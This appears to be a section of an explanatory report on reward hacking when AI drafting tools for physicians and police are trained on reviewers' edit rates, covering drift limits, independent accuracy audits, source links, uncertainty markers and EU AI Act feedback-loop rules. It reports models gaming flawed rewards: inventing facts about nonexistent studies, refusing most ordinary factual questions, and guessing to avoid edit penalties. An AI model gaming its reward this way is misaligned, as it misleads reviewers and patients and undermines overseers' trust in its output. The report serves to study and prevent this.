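Developers already limit how far a model can move from the original, through the penalty that β controls. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, explain when this protects against reward hacking. They assume that the proxy and the true goal have a positive correlation, r, in the original model's behavior. Reward hacking occurs when optimizing the proxy leaves the model worse at the true goal than it was originally. They prove that

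true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

Both gains are in standard deviations of the original model's scores. The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how far the trained model has moved from the original, and it grows very quickly when the trained model produces text the original would almost never produce.

Suppose χ² is 4. If r is 0.8, the proxy must improve by more than 1.2 standard deviations before the formula guarantees any real improvement. If r is 0.5, it must improve by more than 1.7. A weaker proxy therefore needs a tighter limit on χ².

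Laidlaw and colleagues tested limits on how far a language model can drift from the original during training, using a large reward model as the true goal and a smaller one as the proxy. The original model's true score was 16.4. Training without a limit reduced it to 9.2, while training with the usual limit raised it to 16.8 and with a limit based on χ² to 16.9. In this test, limiting drift prevented a large loss but raised the score only slightly, and the choice of limit made little difference.

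The theorem does not help in the two-draft example because the original model's false drafts already need fewer edits than its true ones. Limiting drift can keep a model from producing strange new text, but it cannot fix a common fault in the original model's drafts that reviewers seldom notice. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, by Wang and colleagues, likewise concludes that reducing optimization pressure does not repair an unreliable reward.

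#### Keeping one measure out of training

A vendor also needs a measure of accuracy that it never trains on. It has to check new drafts from the trained model, by auditing them against the source or comparing them with independently written replies. Testing the reward model on old data isn't enough. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, explains that a reward model can predict people's past choices well and still fail on the kinds of text that optimization produces.

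Developers should keep checking edit data against accuracy as training continues. In one run in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, after 50 training steps, 7% of the improvement in the proxy came without a matching improvement in true quality. By step 600, that share had risen to 39%.

Audits that set penalties can't also serve as this independent measure, because the model is trained on their results. For this reason, Wang and colleagues measured their main outcome with judges from a different model family. A vendor could similarly use one set of auditors for training and another for its public accuracy figures. If it then tried 30 versions and released the one with the best public figure, those figures would also become a target, though a much weaker one than a training reward.

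### Making drafts easier to check

The tool can also make errors easier to find by linking each statement to the part of the transcript or chart that supports it. A physician who sees "tremor in the left hand" could click the phrase and read the patient's words. Suppose this raises the detection probability for draft B from 0.2 to 0.7. Before any training, average edits would rise from 4.0 to 6.5 per draft, while the share of drafts with a retained error would fall from 40% to 15%. A vendor watching only the edit rate would think the links had made its product worse.

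The links would also improve later training, because B would now average seven edits and A six. This holds in the example, but real links might raise detection much less. The AI reviewer in *Counting the Bandages* caught more errors when it looked up more lines of the source. A busy physician, however, may not click the links, and the mere presence of a link could make a sentence look reliable. The linked passage may also contain the same transcription error as the draft. Links don't help physicians notice facts that the draft leaves out, unless the tool separately lists the parts of the source it did not use.

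Drafts can also mark uncertainty, for example with "[confirm which hand]". Like the placeholders in Draft One's police reports, these markers raise the edit rate even when they prevent errors. The model will learn to guess if training counts those edits against it, and to use markers everywhere if they carry no penalty.

*Rent-Seeking Language Models* gives evidence of both problems. One flawed reward model gave higher scores to confident details, and the models trained on it invented facts about nonexistent studies, laws and companies in 97% to 100% of tests. Another gave higher scores to displays of diligence. The models trained on it invented far less but left 67% to 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, usually explaining how to look up the answer instead.

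A small fixed penalty for each marker, combined with audits, could avoid both extremes. Suppose a marker counts as one edit, correcting a wrong hand also counts as one, and reviewers notice the mistake 20% of the time. An auditor checks 5% of unedited drafts and adds a penalty of 100 edits for each mistake found. The expected penalty for a wrong guess is then 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05 × 100 = 4.2 edits, so the model does better to use a marker whenever its chance of being wrong is above 1/4.2, or about 24%. Without the audit, a wrong guess would add only 0.2 edits on average, so the model would never use a marker, even with no idea which hand was correct.

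Markers still take up reviewers' time, and reviewers who see too many would learn to fill them in without thinking. Developers could reserve markers for details that matter, such as doses, dates and sides of the body.

### The EU rule on feedback loops

The European Commission's *Article 15* page gives the EU AI Act's rule for high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Developers must design these systems to minimize the risk that biased output will affect the system's later input, which the act calls a feedback loop. They must also take appropriate measures against any loops that remain.

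*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a legal analysis, describes a feedback loop as a cycle in which a model's output changes the data it later receives. An AI scribe that trains on signed notes containing its own uncorrected mistakes seems to fit this description. But the article does not mention edits or say which measures are appropriate. It's also unclear whether a system "continues to learn" if its vendor retrains the model privately and releases a new version every few months.

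The same article requires developers to include a high-risk system's accuracy and accuracy metrics in its instructions. It doesn't specify which metrics are acceptable, although it requires the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks. An edit rate would be a poor accuracy metric for the same reasons it is a poor training target.

These rules will not apply to many drafting tools, because a system is high-risk under the act only if it has a use listed in Annex III or is part of certain regulated products under Annex I. Annex III includes some law enforcement uses, and Annex I covers medical devices, so whether a police or clinical tool is high-risk depends on what it does.

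The rules are not yet in force. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment from July 2026, sets the current timetable:

| Systems | Date |
|---|---|
| High-risk uses in Annex III | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk products under Annex I | August 2, 2028 |
| Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | August 2, 2030 |

Other high-risk systems already on the market before the rules apply to them are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. A vendor could therefore argue that routine retraining on edits isn't a significant design change.

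Developers of high-risk systems must also monitor them after release. The European Commission's *Recital 155* page describes this monitoring as key to managing risks from systems that keep learning, but it should not cover sensitive operational data from law enforcement. For a police drafting tool, this exclusion could apply to the recordings and reports an auditor would need to find errors that officers missed.
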